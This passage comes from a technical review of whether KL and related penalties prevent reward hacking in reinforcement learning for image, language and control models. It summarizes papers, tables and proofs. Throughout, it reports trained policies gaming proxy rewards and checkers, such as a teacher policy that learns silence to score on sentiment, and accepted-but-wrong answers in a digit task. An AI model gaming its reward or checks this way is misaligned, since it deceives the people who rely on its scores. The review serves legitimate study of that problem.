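| Untrained | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
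| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The KL penalty was clearly sensitive to what the reward changed here. Preference scores and diversity fell sharply without the penalty but not with it. However, the runs had the same number of steps but reached different rewards, so the penalized model may look better partly because it had changed less during training.

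GARDO applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of samples whose reward looks least trustworthy. It calculates each image's uncertainty as the share of the batch that the image outscores on the proxy reward, minus the average share it outscores on two other scoring models, Aesthetic and ImageReward. An image that outscores 90% of the batch on the proxy but an average of 35% on the others has an uncertainty of 0.55. GARDO also resets the reference model to the current policy when the divergence passes a threshold or after a set number of steps, and it scales the credit for good images by how much they differ from their nearest neighbour in the group.

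An exploit that also fools the two other scoring models will pass the gate. Each reset returns the measured divergence to zero, so a low value no longer shows that the model has stayed close to the original. The evaluation isn't fully independent, because Aesthetic and ImageReward control the gate and are also among the "unseen" test scores. The gate doesn't use HPSv3, and GARDO's HPSv3 score on GenEval was somewhat below the untrained model's.

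Scores for single images can also fail to show a loss of variety. In a run by Passaro and colleagues with β = 1, ImageReward rose from 0.84 to 1.12 in the first 30 steps while diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179. GARDO's diversity result is therefore more informative than another preference score would be.

He and colleagues also tested how much a penalty on every sample lowers accuracy. They trained models to draw one to nine objects, then asked for ten. Before this training, the model succeeded 1% of the time. After it, accuracy was 9% with β = 0.04, 27% with β = 0.01, 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO.

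Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, report another case where the damage showed up in the divergence. Their method trains the policy so that differences in log-probability between images for the same prompt match the differences in reward. Comparing images within a prompt cancels the normalizing constant $Z$, which can't be computed for an image model. The log-probabilities are measured relative to a moving reference that follows the policy, and a separate anchor ties the policy to the original model.

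When the moving reference followed the trained model too quickly, the images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds, while the KL from the original model became large and unstable. Strengthening the anchor to the original model generally made the images look better but slowed learning, as expected if the earlier coefficient had been too weak.

### When a stronger penalty pulls towards a poor reference

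Image models usually generate with classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler amplifies the difference. Unguided images tend to be less clear and follow the prompt less well. Many reinforcement learning methods skip guidance during training to save time, and penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model's unguided prediction. Zhu and colleagues argue that a strong penalty of this kind pulls the policy towards low-quality images.

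They use the guided prediction as the anchor instead. They also multiply the penalty by the image's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, which holds high-scoring images closer to the reference than low-scoring ones. On text rendering, their model reached an accuracy of 0.92 and kept the untrained model's ImageReward of 0.87. DiffusionNFT, an earlier method that trains without guidance, reached an accuracy of 0.97, but its ImageReward fell to −0.81. The two methods differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guided anchor. One ablation varies both guidance and the anchor's strength, but the paper discusses only the strength.

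Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*. They trained the image model Z-Image on four rewards, each with a default KL penalty and a larger one. The table shows three automatic measures of image quality, with arrows from the score under the default penalty to the score under the larger one.

| Model | CLIP-IQA | MANIQA | DEQA |
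|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no guidance | 0.62 | 0.35 | 3.02 |
| Pretrained, guidance scale 5 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 3.92 |
| Trained on GenEval | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.39 → 0.35 | 3.24 → 3.17 |
| Trained on PickScore | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.39 → 0.35 | 3.71 → 3.47 |
| Trained on HPSv2.1 | 0.80 → 0.53 | 0.45 → 0.35 | 4.05 → 3.38 |
| Trained on several rewards | 0.74 → 0.65 | 0.41 → 0.38 | 3.87 → 3.51 |

The larger penalty lowered all 12 scores towards the unguided model's, and sometimes below them. This suggests that the problem was a poor reference model. Strengthening a penalty that was blind to the reward's changes would have left the scores about where they were, and strengthening one that was only too weak should have improved them. Scores for following the prompt fit this explanation less well, since they rose under two of the rewards and barely changed under the other two. The KL penalty may have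 preserved quality for He and colleagues because they built on FlowGRPO, which uses guidance during training, so their reference was probably better.

Zheng and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the network's predictions in a direction almost perpendicular to the change that guidance makes, at 93.5° on average. Rotating the learned change towards guidance while keeping its length made images clearer and closer to the prompt, but lowered the reward. At a given noised state, a squared-difference penalty has the same value for every such rotation, so it limits the size of the change without distinguishing the useful direction from the harmful one.

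The paper's own method, conditional contrast regularization (CCR), explicitly favours the guidance direction. It adds noise to the policy's current estimate of the finished image, finds the difference between the reference model's predictions with and without the prompt, and pushes the estimate a fixed distance in the direction of that difference. With the GenEval reward, CCR reached a CLIP-IQA score of 0.96 and a reward of 0.960, compared with 0.75 and 0.938 under the default KL penalty.

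CCR's push is just as large when the policy and the reference are identical, so it isn't a divergence penalty and can overshoot. Its CLIP-IQA scores of 0.93 to 0.97 are all above the guided model's 0.88, and with several rewards combined, a measure of sharpness reached 2,063, compared with 1,279 for the guided model. Automatic scores don't measure whether people would like the sharper images better.

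Zheng and colleagues also ran DDRL and GARDO on Z-Image. Under all four rewards, DDRL beat the larger KL penalty on all three quality measures but reached a slightly lower reward. GARDO reached a lower reward than the default KL penalty in every case. On GenEval it scored 0.758, against 0.938 for the default penalty, whereas He and colleagues had reported 0.95 for GARDO with Stable Diffusion. GARDO's advantage may depend on the base model or on settings that don't carry over.

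## Can the penalty be measured in a compressed representation?

A developer can measure the penalty on a short list of numbers instead of the full text or image. Researchers call the space of such numbers a "latent space", whether the numbers are codes that a fixed decoder turns into the output or features that an encoder computes from a finished output. The KL measured on codes is never smaller than the output's KL, but the KL measured on features can understate it.

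### Why a distance between codes guarantees little

A squared distance between codes is easier to compute than a KL but, like the velocity anchor on a noise-free sampler, it doesn't limit the KL. Suppose a code is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the decoder maps alternating stripes of codes, each 0.001 wide, to an honest answer and an exploit. Shifting every honest code into the nearest exploit stripe moves it by at most about 0.0005. The average squared distance is below one ten-millionth, but the share of exploits rises from 50% to 100%. The KL between codes reflects this change, because it is at least as large as the KL between outputs, which is 0.69 nats.

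Real decoders are smoother than this one, but a developer can't tell how smooth from the distance alone. The opposite error is also possible, since moving between two distant codes adds a large penalty even if both decode to the same image.

### A reward model with a bottleneck

The most developed case for penalizing compressed features comes from *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a reward model of the same name, designed to ignore whatever doesn't affect people's preferences. A language model reads the prompt and response and produces a code of 128 or 256 numbers, each with its own amount of random noise. A small network turns the code into a score. Training rewards the model for predicting which of two responses people preferred, and penalizes the KL divergence between the code's distribution and a standard Gaussian. Storing a detail in the code increases this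 penalty, so the model should keep only details that help it predict preferences.

The 2024 experiments used a larger reward model in place of human judges, so the true reward was known. With an ordinary reward model, the true reward fell late in training while the proxy reward kept rising. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even when Miao and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 25% of the preference data. This is good evidence for using the bottleneck to build a reward model, but those runs had no penalty on the code.

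A year later, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) introduced the penalty in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They examined where hacked responses fall among the codes, using GPT-4 to label a response as hacked if it was highly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the hacked responses lay far from the codes of the reference model's responses, while the trained models' normal responses stayed among them.

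### The distance, the penalty and the outlier test

"Far" here means the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations instead of raw units. If $s$ is a response's code, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference model's codes, the distance is

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

Suppose a code has two unrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. A response that differs from the mean by 5 on the first number is half a standard deviation away. A response that differs by 0.5 on the second is five standard deviations away, although its raw distance is ten times smaller. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this difference in spread. Miao and colleagues compared it with raw distance and the angle between codes on one model and dataset, and only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones.

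The penalty subtracts $\gamma D(s)$ from each response's reward, where $\gamma$ is the penalty coefficient. The mean and covariance only have to be computed once, so this penalty doesn't require the reference model during training.

The same distance can be used to test for hacking. If the reference codes follow a Gaussian distribution in $k$ dimensions, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. A response counts as an outlier if its $D^2$ is above the 99th percentile of that distribution. The Mahalanobis outlier probability is the share of the policy's responses that are outliers. With an ordinary reward model, it stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Stopping Llama2-7B's training at that point gave better results than a token-level KL penalty on both datasets tested.

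Before the test, the paper filters the reference codes to make them closer to Gaussian and applies a mapping that makes hacked responses stand out, so the 1% isn't a true error rate.

### What the win rates show

For the main comparison, Miao and colleagues trained each of four models on an even mix of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They tuned the KL coefficient by hand, choosing from eight values between 0.0001 and 1. GPT-4 then compared pairs of responses, with each pair shown in both orders. All runs below used InfoRM as the reward model, so only the penalty differs. The table gives the latent penalty's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

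| Model | Helpfulness: lead over KL | Helpfulness: lead over no penalty | Harmlessness: lead over KL | Harmlessness: lead over no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 44.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 22.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 45.6 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 25.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 12.1 | 6.1 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 15.2 |

On the helpfulness prompts, the latent penalty won 51% to 62% of comparisons with KL and lost 13% to 17%. But it was only slightly better than no penalty, so most of its lead over KL comes from the KL penalty making results worse. InfoRM had already removed the visible hacking on these prompts, so there was little left for a penalty to prevent.

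Hacking did persist on the harmlessness prompts, and both penalties helped there. The latent penalty won 30% to 33% of comparisons with KL and lost 24% to 28%. Results were similar on two other test sets, which no model had trained on. The latent penalty won 41% to 50% of comparisons with KL on AlpacaFarm's general instructions and 32% to 37% on the safety prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF.

The latent penalty stopped the hacking about as well as KL did, perhaps a little better, and did much less damage on prompts where there was no hacking to stop. The same KL coefficient applied to both kinds of prompt, and a value strong enough to stop the hacking was probably too strong for the other prompts.

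These results depend on GPT-4 both as the judge and as the detector of hacking. The three criteria it uses to detect hacking describe faults that are easy to see, so a fluent, relevant but false answer wouldn't count as hacked. No experiment tested the latent penalty against a known true reward.

### Features that the reward itself reads

InfoRM scores a response using only its code. A KL penalty on that code therefore meets the earlier safety condition, which requires responses with the same summary to earn the same reward.

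The reward alone also meets the condition, though it contains far less information than a code of 128 numbers. In the earlier programming task, a label that records only whether the reward was 0, 1 or 2 separates the exploit from the honest answer. A KL penalty on that label limits the exploit to 2% of outputs, as the full penalty does.

An ordinary reward model's last hidden layer also meets the condition, since the score is a linear function of it. But Miao and colleagues found that outliers in that layer were not a reliable sign of hacking, because the codes were more scattered and normal responses appeared among the outliers. They had reported the same contrast in 2024, and they attribute it to details irrelevant to preferences, which the bottleneck removes and an ordinary model keeps. On this account, a distance penalty in the ordinary model would still react to hacking but would also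 penalize many harmless changes, so a useful summary has to contain what the reward depends on and little else.

### What a distance from the average misses

The safety condition concerns a KL divergence between distributions of codes, whereas the Mahalanobis penalty assigns each response a fixed value that does not depend on the policy's other responses.

Suppose one number in the code is −1 for refusals and +1 for answers, and the reference model produces half of each. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so every response is at a distance of 1 from the mean. A policy that refuses everything therefore receives the same penalty as the reference model, although the KL divergence between their code distributions is 0.69 nats. A strange response with a code of 0 receives no penalty. The bottleneck makes such separate groups less likely because it pulls all codes towards a single Gaussian,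 and needless refusals did stand out in the experiments.

The penalty also depends on the number of dimensions. In a Gaussian cloud with 128 dimensions, a typical point lies about 11.3 standard deviations from the mean, because small deviations in each dimension add up. At the paper's preferred coefficient, γ = 0.1, even the reference model would receive a penalty of about 1.13 per response. A policy could reduce this penalty by writing only the most average responses, which would make its output less varied. The main comparisons measure quality and hacking, so they wouldn't show this loss of variety.

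A large change in one number can also have little effect on the overall distance. If training shifts one of the 128 numbers by three standard deviations, the KL is 4.5 nats, but the typical distance rises only from 11.3 to 11.7. The penalty grows by 0.04, and a chi-squared test on the unprocessed codes would flag about 4% of responses instead of 1%. A response that is 11.3 standard deviations from the mean on one number and exactly average on the other 127 would have a typical distance. The hacked responses that GPT-4 identified had much larger distances, so the penalty worked on them, but subtler hacking might not produce such large distances.

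Miao and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for the penalty. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the code, and the preference data leave some uncertainty about the weights. The worst-case reward for a response is then its estimated reward minus a multiple of its distance. Training with the penalty therefore scores unfamiliar responses by their worst case, an approach called pessimistic reinforcement learning. The argument applies only to a linear reward, whereas InfoRM's score comes from a multilayer network. It also requires the compared responses to come from the reference model, but in the experiments the comparisons came from Anthropic's datasets and the reference model was fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations.

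The linear case also has a drawback, which is that the penalty either prevents a shift or fails to limit it. If the reward rises by $a$ for each standard deviation in some direction, a response $m$ standard deviations out gains $am$ in reward and incurs a penalty of $\gamma m$. Moving further out therefore lowers the total when γ is larger than $a$ and raises it when γ is smaller. A KL penalty with coefficient β would instead produce an average shift of $a/\beta$. Real scores level off, so training needn't be this abrupt, but the one published test fits a threshold. With Llama2-7B on harmlessness prompts, hacking continued at values of γ below 0.1 and largely stopped at 0.1 and above.

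### What the reward and the encoder ignore

Replacing the distance with an exact KL between codes would fix the faults described in the last few paragraphs, but it would still protect only what the code records. If a correct date and an incorrect one have the same code, neither the reward nor the penalty favours the correct one, so accuracy can drift as a side effect of other updates. A KL on the text would oppose that drift. The bottleneck increases this risk because it is designed to discard whatever doesn't help predict preferences, and people comparing two answers often don't check dates.

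Encoder errors cause a related problem. If the encoder gives confident nonsense the same code as an excellent answer, the nonsense gets a high score and an ordinary distance. A full KL penalty would let both become more common but keep their ratio fixed, while a penalty on codes lets the nonsense replace the excellent answers if it is easier to learn.

The encoder also stays fixed while the policy changes. It learned from pairs of responses that people had compared, so its codes for a new kind of text may be arbitrary. A developer who retrains the reward model partway through has to recompute the mean and covariance, because the new codes won't mean the same thing as the old ones.

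### Penalizing the starting noise

An upstream code avoids these blind spots as long as the decoder stays fixed. Kim and colleagues use a network to nudge the starting noise of a frozen generator, and they show how to get a usable bound from a squared length. Their method adds the nudge $m$ and fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the starting noise, then rescales the result to the starting noise's original length.

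The proof first considers a nudge of zero. Fresh noise then changes only the direction, and every direction remains equally likely, so the result is still standard Gaussian noise. Next, it compares pairs consisting of the original noise and the random step, with and without the nudge. Their KL is the average of $\|m\|^2/2\sigma^2$, from the formula for two Gaussians with equal variance. The same rescaling turns each pair into a corrected noise, so by the data-processing inequality

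$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{corrected noise} \,\|\, \text{original noise}) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\|m\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Because the generator is frozen, the bound also covers the finished images.

The squared length bounds the divergence only because fresh noise is added. In the stripes example, a step of 0.0005 followed by random noise of 0.2 can't reliably land on a chosen stripe, so the outputs stay almost evenly split. As σ shrinks, the policy can target stripes more precisely, and the bound grows without limit. The guarantee also requires the same fresh noise when the model is in use, which the method includes.

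Keeping the noise's length normal isn't enough by itself. Typical Gaussian noise with 16,384 numbers has a length of about 128, and so does a regular pattern that alternates between +1 and −1. The Gaussian density depends only on length, so a density check would accept the pattern too, even though it has no random structure and the generator was probably never trained on anything like it. But a nudge that turned typical noise into this pattern would raise the KL bound to about 410,000 nats at σ = 0.2, the value used for images.

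With so many dimensions, the bound also tightly restricts small changes. Changing each of the 16,384 numbers by just 0.01 already comes to 20 nats, whether or not anyone could see the difference.

With SDXL-Turbo, a one-step image model, the trained nudge raised ImageReward from 0.76 to 1.02 and PickScore from 21.9 to 22.7. After 800 training steps, two measures of variety among images for the same prompt were 99% to 106% of their original values. Searching through many noises for each image gave higher rewards than the nudge, with an ImageReward of 1.20 for the best of 800 tries.

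The method also worked on protein structures, where the reward measures whether software can find an amino-acid sequence predicted to fold into the generated shape. The share of structures that passed rose from 15% to 31% with one generator and from 29% to 42% with a larger one. Variety fell slightly on one measure. The final test used the same prediction software as the reward, so it couldn't identify structures that passed only because of that software's errors.

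### Latent actions in control

*LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the upstream idea to offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from recorded behaviour and can't try new actions. The proxy is a critic, a network that predicts an action's future reward, and it can be badly wrong about actions missing from the data. LASER therefore trains a decoder to turn random points in a ball into actions like those in the data, and the policy chooses a point instead of an action.

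Keeping the policy inside the ball rules out most unfamiliar actions, but it isn't a divergence penalty, because a policy can put all its probability on one point without leaving the ball. In a small navigation task, a policy with only this restriction became almost deterministic and settled on a false peak in the critic's predictions, and the agents got stuck against a wall.

LASER adds a reward for entropy, with coefficient α. For a policy on a ball,

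$$\text{entropy} = \ln(\text{volume}) - \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{uniform})$$

The volume is constant, so the entropy reward is a KL penalty on the latent point. Confining the policy to 1% of the ball gives a penalty of at least ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, regardless of the distance between the points. In the navigation task, the agents then found their way around the wall.

Zhang and colleagues treat this entropy term as separate from a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. But in their main set-up, the decoder turns uniformly distributed points into an imitation of that behaviour, and the critic's score depends only on the decoded action. The optimal distribution of actions is therefore the same as under an ordinary KL penalty towards that imitation. As evidence that the two are separate, they trained a decoder on a non-uniform distribution of points and got similar success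 rates, but they tested this on only one task.

The main experiments cover 20 movement and manipulation tasks, each with a clean and a noisy dataset. LASER's success rate was at least 95% of the best method's in 34 of the 40 task-dataset pairs. It used the same hyperparameters throughout, although most rival methods had theirs tuned by environment and dataset. Success is separate from the critic's score, so these experiments test for proxy errors more directly than the image and protein experiments do. One rival, QAM, aims for the same kind of optimum directly in the space of actions, so LASER's advantage over it probably comes from easier training, not from a different trade-off between reward and divergence.

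On the task used for this test, values of the coefficient α between 0.05 and 0.2 worked about equally well. Results worsened on the clean data at 0.033 and on both datasets at 0.33.

LASER's decoder keeps learning from the data while the policy trains. At any moment, the latent KL limits how far the policy's actions are from the decoder's current imitation of the data, but not how far that imitation is from the data. If the decoder turns some latent points into actions that nobody recorded, sampling points uniformly also produces those actions, so there is no penalty for using them as often as uniform sampling does.

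## Does an exact penalty on whole outputs prevent reward hacking?

An exact KL penalty on whole outputs doesn't prevent reward hacking. It measures every change in the policy's output distribution, so it avoids the gaps left by summaries, partial gradients and added noise. But the policy can still hack if the proxy reward for doing so is large enough, if the reference model already gives the hack some probability, or if the penalty coefficient is too small.

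### Rewards with heavy tails

The formula for the optimal policy works only if its normalizing constant $Z$ is finite. If the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, $Z$ is infinite for every β. No optimal policy then exists, and a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this with a simple construction. Pick a high threshold $t$, make rewards above $t$ more common while keeping their relative proportions, and scale everything else down slightly. In one of their examples, the reference model's rewards follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail shrinks like $1/t^3$. The policy exceeds the threshold with probability $t^{-0.8}$, which gives these values:

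| Threshold $t$ | Policy's outputs above $t$ | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) | Largest gain for a normal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 3.8 | 0.23 | 1.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.063% | 9.5 | 0.012 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 23.8 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

The last column shows the most that any policy could gain at the same KL if the reward had a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. With the heavy tail, the reward rises without limit while the KL falls towards zero, so no coefficient is large enough. (A χ² penalty would come to about 360,000 in the middle row.)

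The policy in the middle row behaves almost exactly like the reference model, apart from about one output in 1,600, so its average true reward barely changes if the true reward has light tails. It has an enormous score but is about as useful as the reference model.

Rewards of 0 or 1 from a checking program are bounded, so this argument doesn't apply to them. For reward models, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The highest-scoring one was very improbable, so writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence, while adding less than 0.03 of reward. They searched only a tiny part of the possible text, but found no sign that heavy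 tails cause the hacking seen in practice.

But light tails aren't enough to make a penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded. They doubt that real errors are independent. In their counterexample, the true reward is normally distributed and the error averages zero at every level of true reward, but only middling answers have errors. Selecting for higher proxy scores then mostly selects middling answers with large errors. The paper says the average true reward approaches 0, but it actually levels off at 1 standard deviation above the mean, the top of the middling range, because answers there need the smallest errors to score highly.

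### A reference model that learned by imitation

A small KL from the reference model doesn't guarantee that a policy behaves like people, even though the reference model learned to predict text that people wrote. Suppose people never take some action, but the reference model has seen too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that takes the action one time in ten has a KL of only 0.37 nats from the reference model, but its KL from the distribution of human behavior is infinite.

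In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator. The imitator assigns weight to every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour so far, with more weight on shorter programs. For each program, there is another that acts identically until some unprecedented event and then starts maximizing the reward. The two programs fit the data equally well until the event, so the second program's weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the first's, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the second program.

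A policy that switches to maximizing the reward at that event therefore has a KL of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over all its remaining steps, however many there are. If the switch took 20 bits to describe, the limit would be 14 nats. A realistic switch would probably take far more bits, because the description has to include a search for high-reward actions. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and the paper proves that this happens extremely slowly.

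Cohen and colleagues also tested a real model, the open language model Mixtral. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's replies, and a policy trained with reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines. The reward was how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. The policy's design capped its total KL divergence from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

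With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half marks. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because after several silences Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less reliably. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

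Ten nats is a generous limit, since it allows a behaviour that started with a probability of 1 in 22,000 to become certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they're right, the policy was further from people than from Mixtral, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. They had first tried a constant penalty coefficient instead of a limit, but either the reward overwhelmed the penalty once the policy found a good strategy, or the policy learned nothing.

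The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator uses 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the policy asks a person for help. As long as the set includes the correct model, the policy's KL divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its KL divergence from the people being imitated. No one has a practical way to build such an imitator for a large language model. The video models raised a related problem, in which a reference network is consulted on unfamiliar states.

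### Limiting distance without choosing a direction

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what a KL penalty guarantees when a checking program accepts some wrong answers. Write $p$ for the probability that the checker accepts a response and $p_H$ for the probability of a hack, meaning a wrong response that it accepts. Training that follows the exact gradient never lowers the objective, so any penalty must come out of a gain in $p$, which can't exceed 1. Starting from the reference model, this gives

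$$\mathrm{KL} \le \frac{1 - p(0)}{\beta}, \qquad |p_H - p_{H,\mathrm{ref}}| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

With an initial acceptance rate of 50% and β = 1, the KL stays below 0.5 nats and the hack probability can change by at most 50 percentage points. If the hack probability starts at 1%, the two-outcome formula from earlier gives a tighter limit, and the probability can rise to at most 22%. At β = 0.001, the KL limit is 500 nats, which allows any amount of hacking.

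Neither these limits nor the penalty depends on which accepted responses are correct. Moya and colleagues use this to prove that no penalty based only on the policy, the reference model and the checker can be guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers. If every accepted response labelled correct is relabelled as a hack, and every hack as correct, the checker's rewards, the penalty and the whole course of training stay the same. An update that makes hacks rarer under one labelling therefore makes correct answers rarer under the other.

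At the optimum under an exact penalty, responses with equal reward keep the proportions they had in the reference model. If the reference model produces 99 correct answers for every hack that earns the same reward, the optimal policy does too, but if it produces equal numbers of each, the optimal policy is wrong about half the time.

Moya and colleagues fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a digit-replacement task with a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those digits. After GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers added a correction based on auditing a quarter of the accepted responses for correctness, 95.2% were correct. This comparison doesn't test a KL penalty,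 but it shows how much even partial information about correctness can help.

### Equal KL, different amounts of hacking

In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws $n$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This involves no training, but the chosen responses still follow a new distribution with its own KL from the reference. The usual formula for this KL, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, is only an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example where the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is.

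The programming task from earlier, where exploits start at 0.5% of outputs and earn twice as much as honest answers, shows how much policies with the same KL can differ. For best-of-16, the formula gives 1.84 nats, but the true KL is 0.79 because many of the sampled responses tie. Here are three policies with a KL of 0.79 nats:

| Policy | Honest | Exploit | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 92.3% | 7.7% | 1.08 |
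| Optimum under a KL penalty, β = 0.345 | 80.7% | 14.7% | 1.10 |
| Only the exploit made more common | 37.1% | 25.5% | 0.88 |

Best-of-16 can't make any output more than 16 times as common, which limits how common a rare exploit can become. The KL-penalized optimum has no such cap, so it gains a little more proxy reward and produces nearly twice as many exploits.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning on real models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and smaller reward models learned from its choices and served as proxies. As optimization continued, the true reward rose and then fell under both methods. With $d$ as the square root of the KL, they fitted these curves:

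$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, different for each method, and β isn't the penalty coefficient. Reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n to improve the true reward, and far more before the true reward began to fall. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy reward. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods have optimized. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

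Later theory suggests that the difference comes from training. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting with long outputs, best-of-n comes close to the optimum of KL-constrained reinforcement learning. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the analysis to models with memory. If best-of-n is close to that optimum, the extra KL in the 2022 experiments probably came from changes that the reward didn't require. The programming task doesn't contradict this, because its outputs aren't long sequences and have only three possible rewards.

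Best-of-n is also vulnerable to reward hacking. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes a proof that it over-optimizes at large $n$ if the reward model has a fixed error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting those methods for response length didn't stop the over-optimization.

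### A sweep of penalty coefficients

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards from a 14-billion-parameter judge that gives a score without reasoning first. They tried KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. With a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality, reward hacking was similar at every coefficient.

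This is good evidence that a KL penalty of the usual kind and size can fail. It is weaker evidence about an exact penalty, because the paper's GRPO objective adds the penalty token by token, a form that usually leaves out later divergence. But an exact penalty might well have failed too at these coefficients. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. If that deviation is treated as fixed and an exploit scores one standard deviation above an honest answer, a coefficient of 0.1 multiplies the exploit's odds relative to the honest answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A coefficient of 1 would multiply them by only 2.7, though it might also stop the policy from learning much.

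### Where penalties do help

A penalty can still delay hacking or stop a policy before it starts to hack. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not improve the true reward. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early still helps if it happens before the true reward falls, but a developer needs some measure of the true reward to choose the right penalty coefficient.

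Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report a much larger benefit. They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with rewards either from a small language-model judge that could see the correct answer or from a fixed rule. The table shows true accuracy on test problems:

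| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

When the judge supplied the reward, the larger model's accuracy collapsed without a penalty but rose well above its starting point with one. The larger model was run only once per setting, but this difference of more than 50 points is unlikely to be chance. When the reward came from the rule, which is harder to fool, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and made little difference to the larger model's. The penalty also helped with a learned reward model, raising a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate on general instructions from 44.2% to 52.8%.

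Gradient regularization, which did best in every row, penalizes the size of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's weights. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks often occur at sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where small changes to the model change the score a lot. The method doesn't tie the policy to a reference model, but the impossibility proof applies to it too, because it uses no information about which accepted answers are correct.

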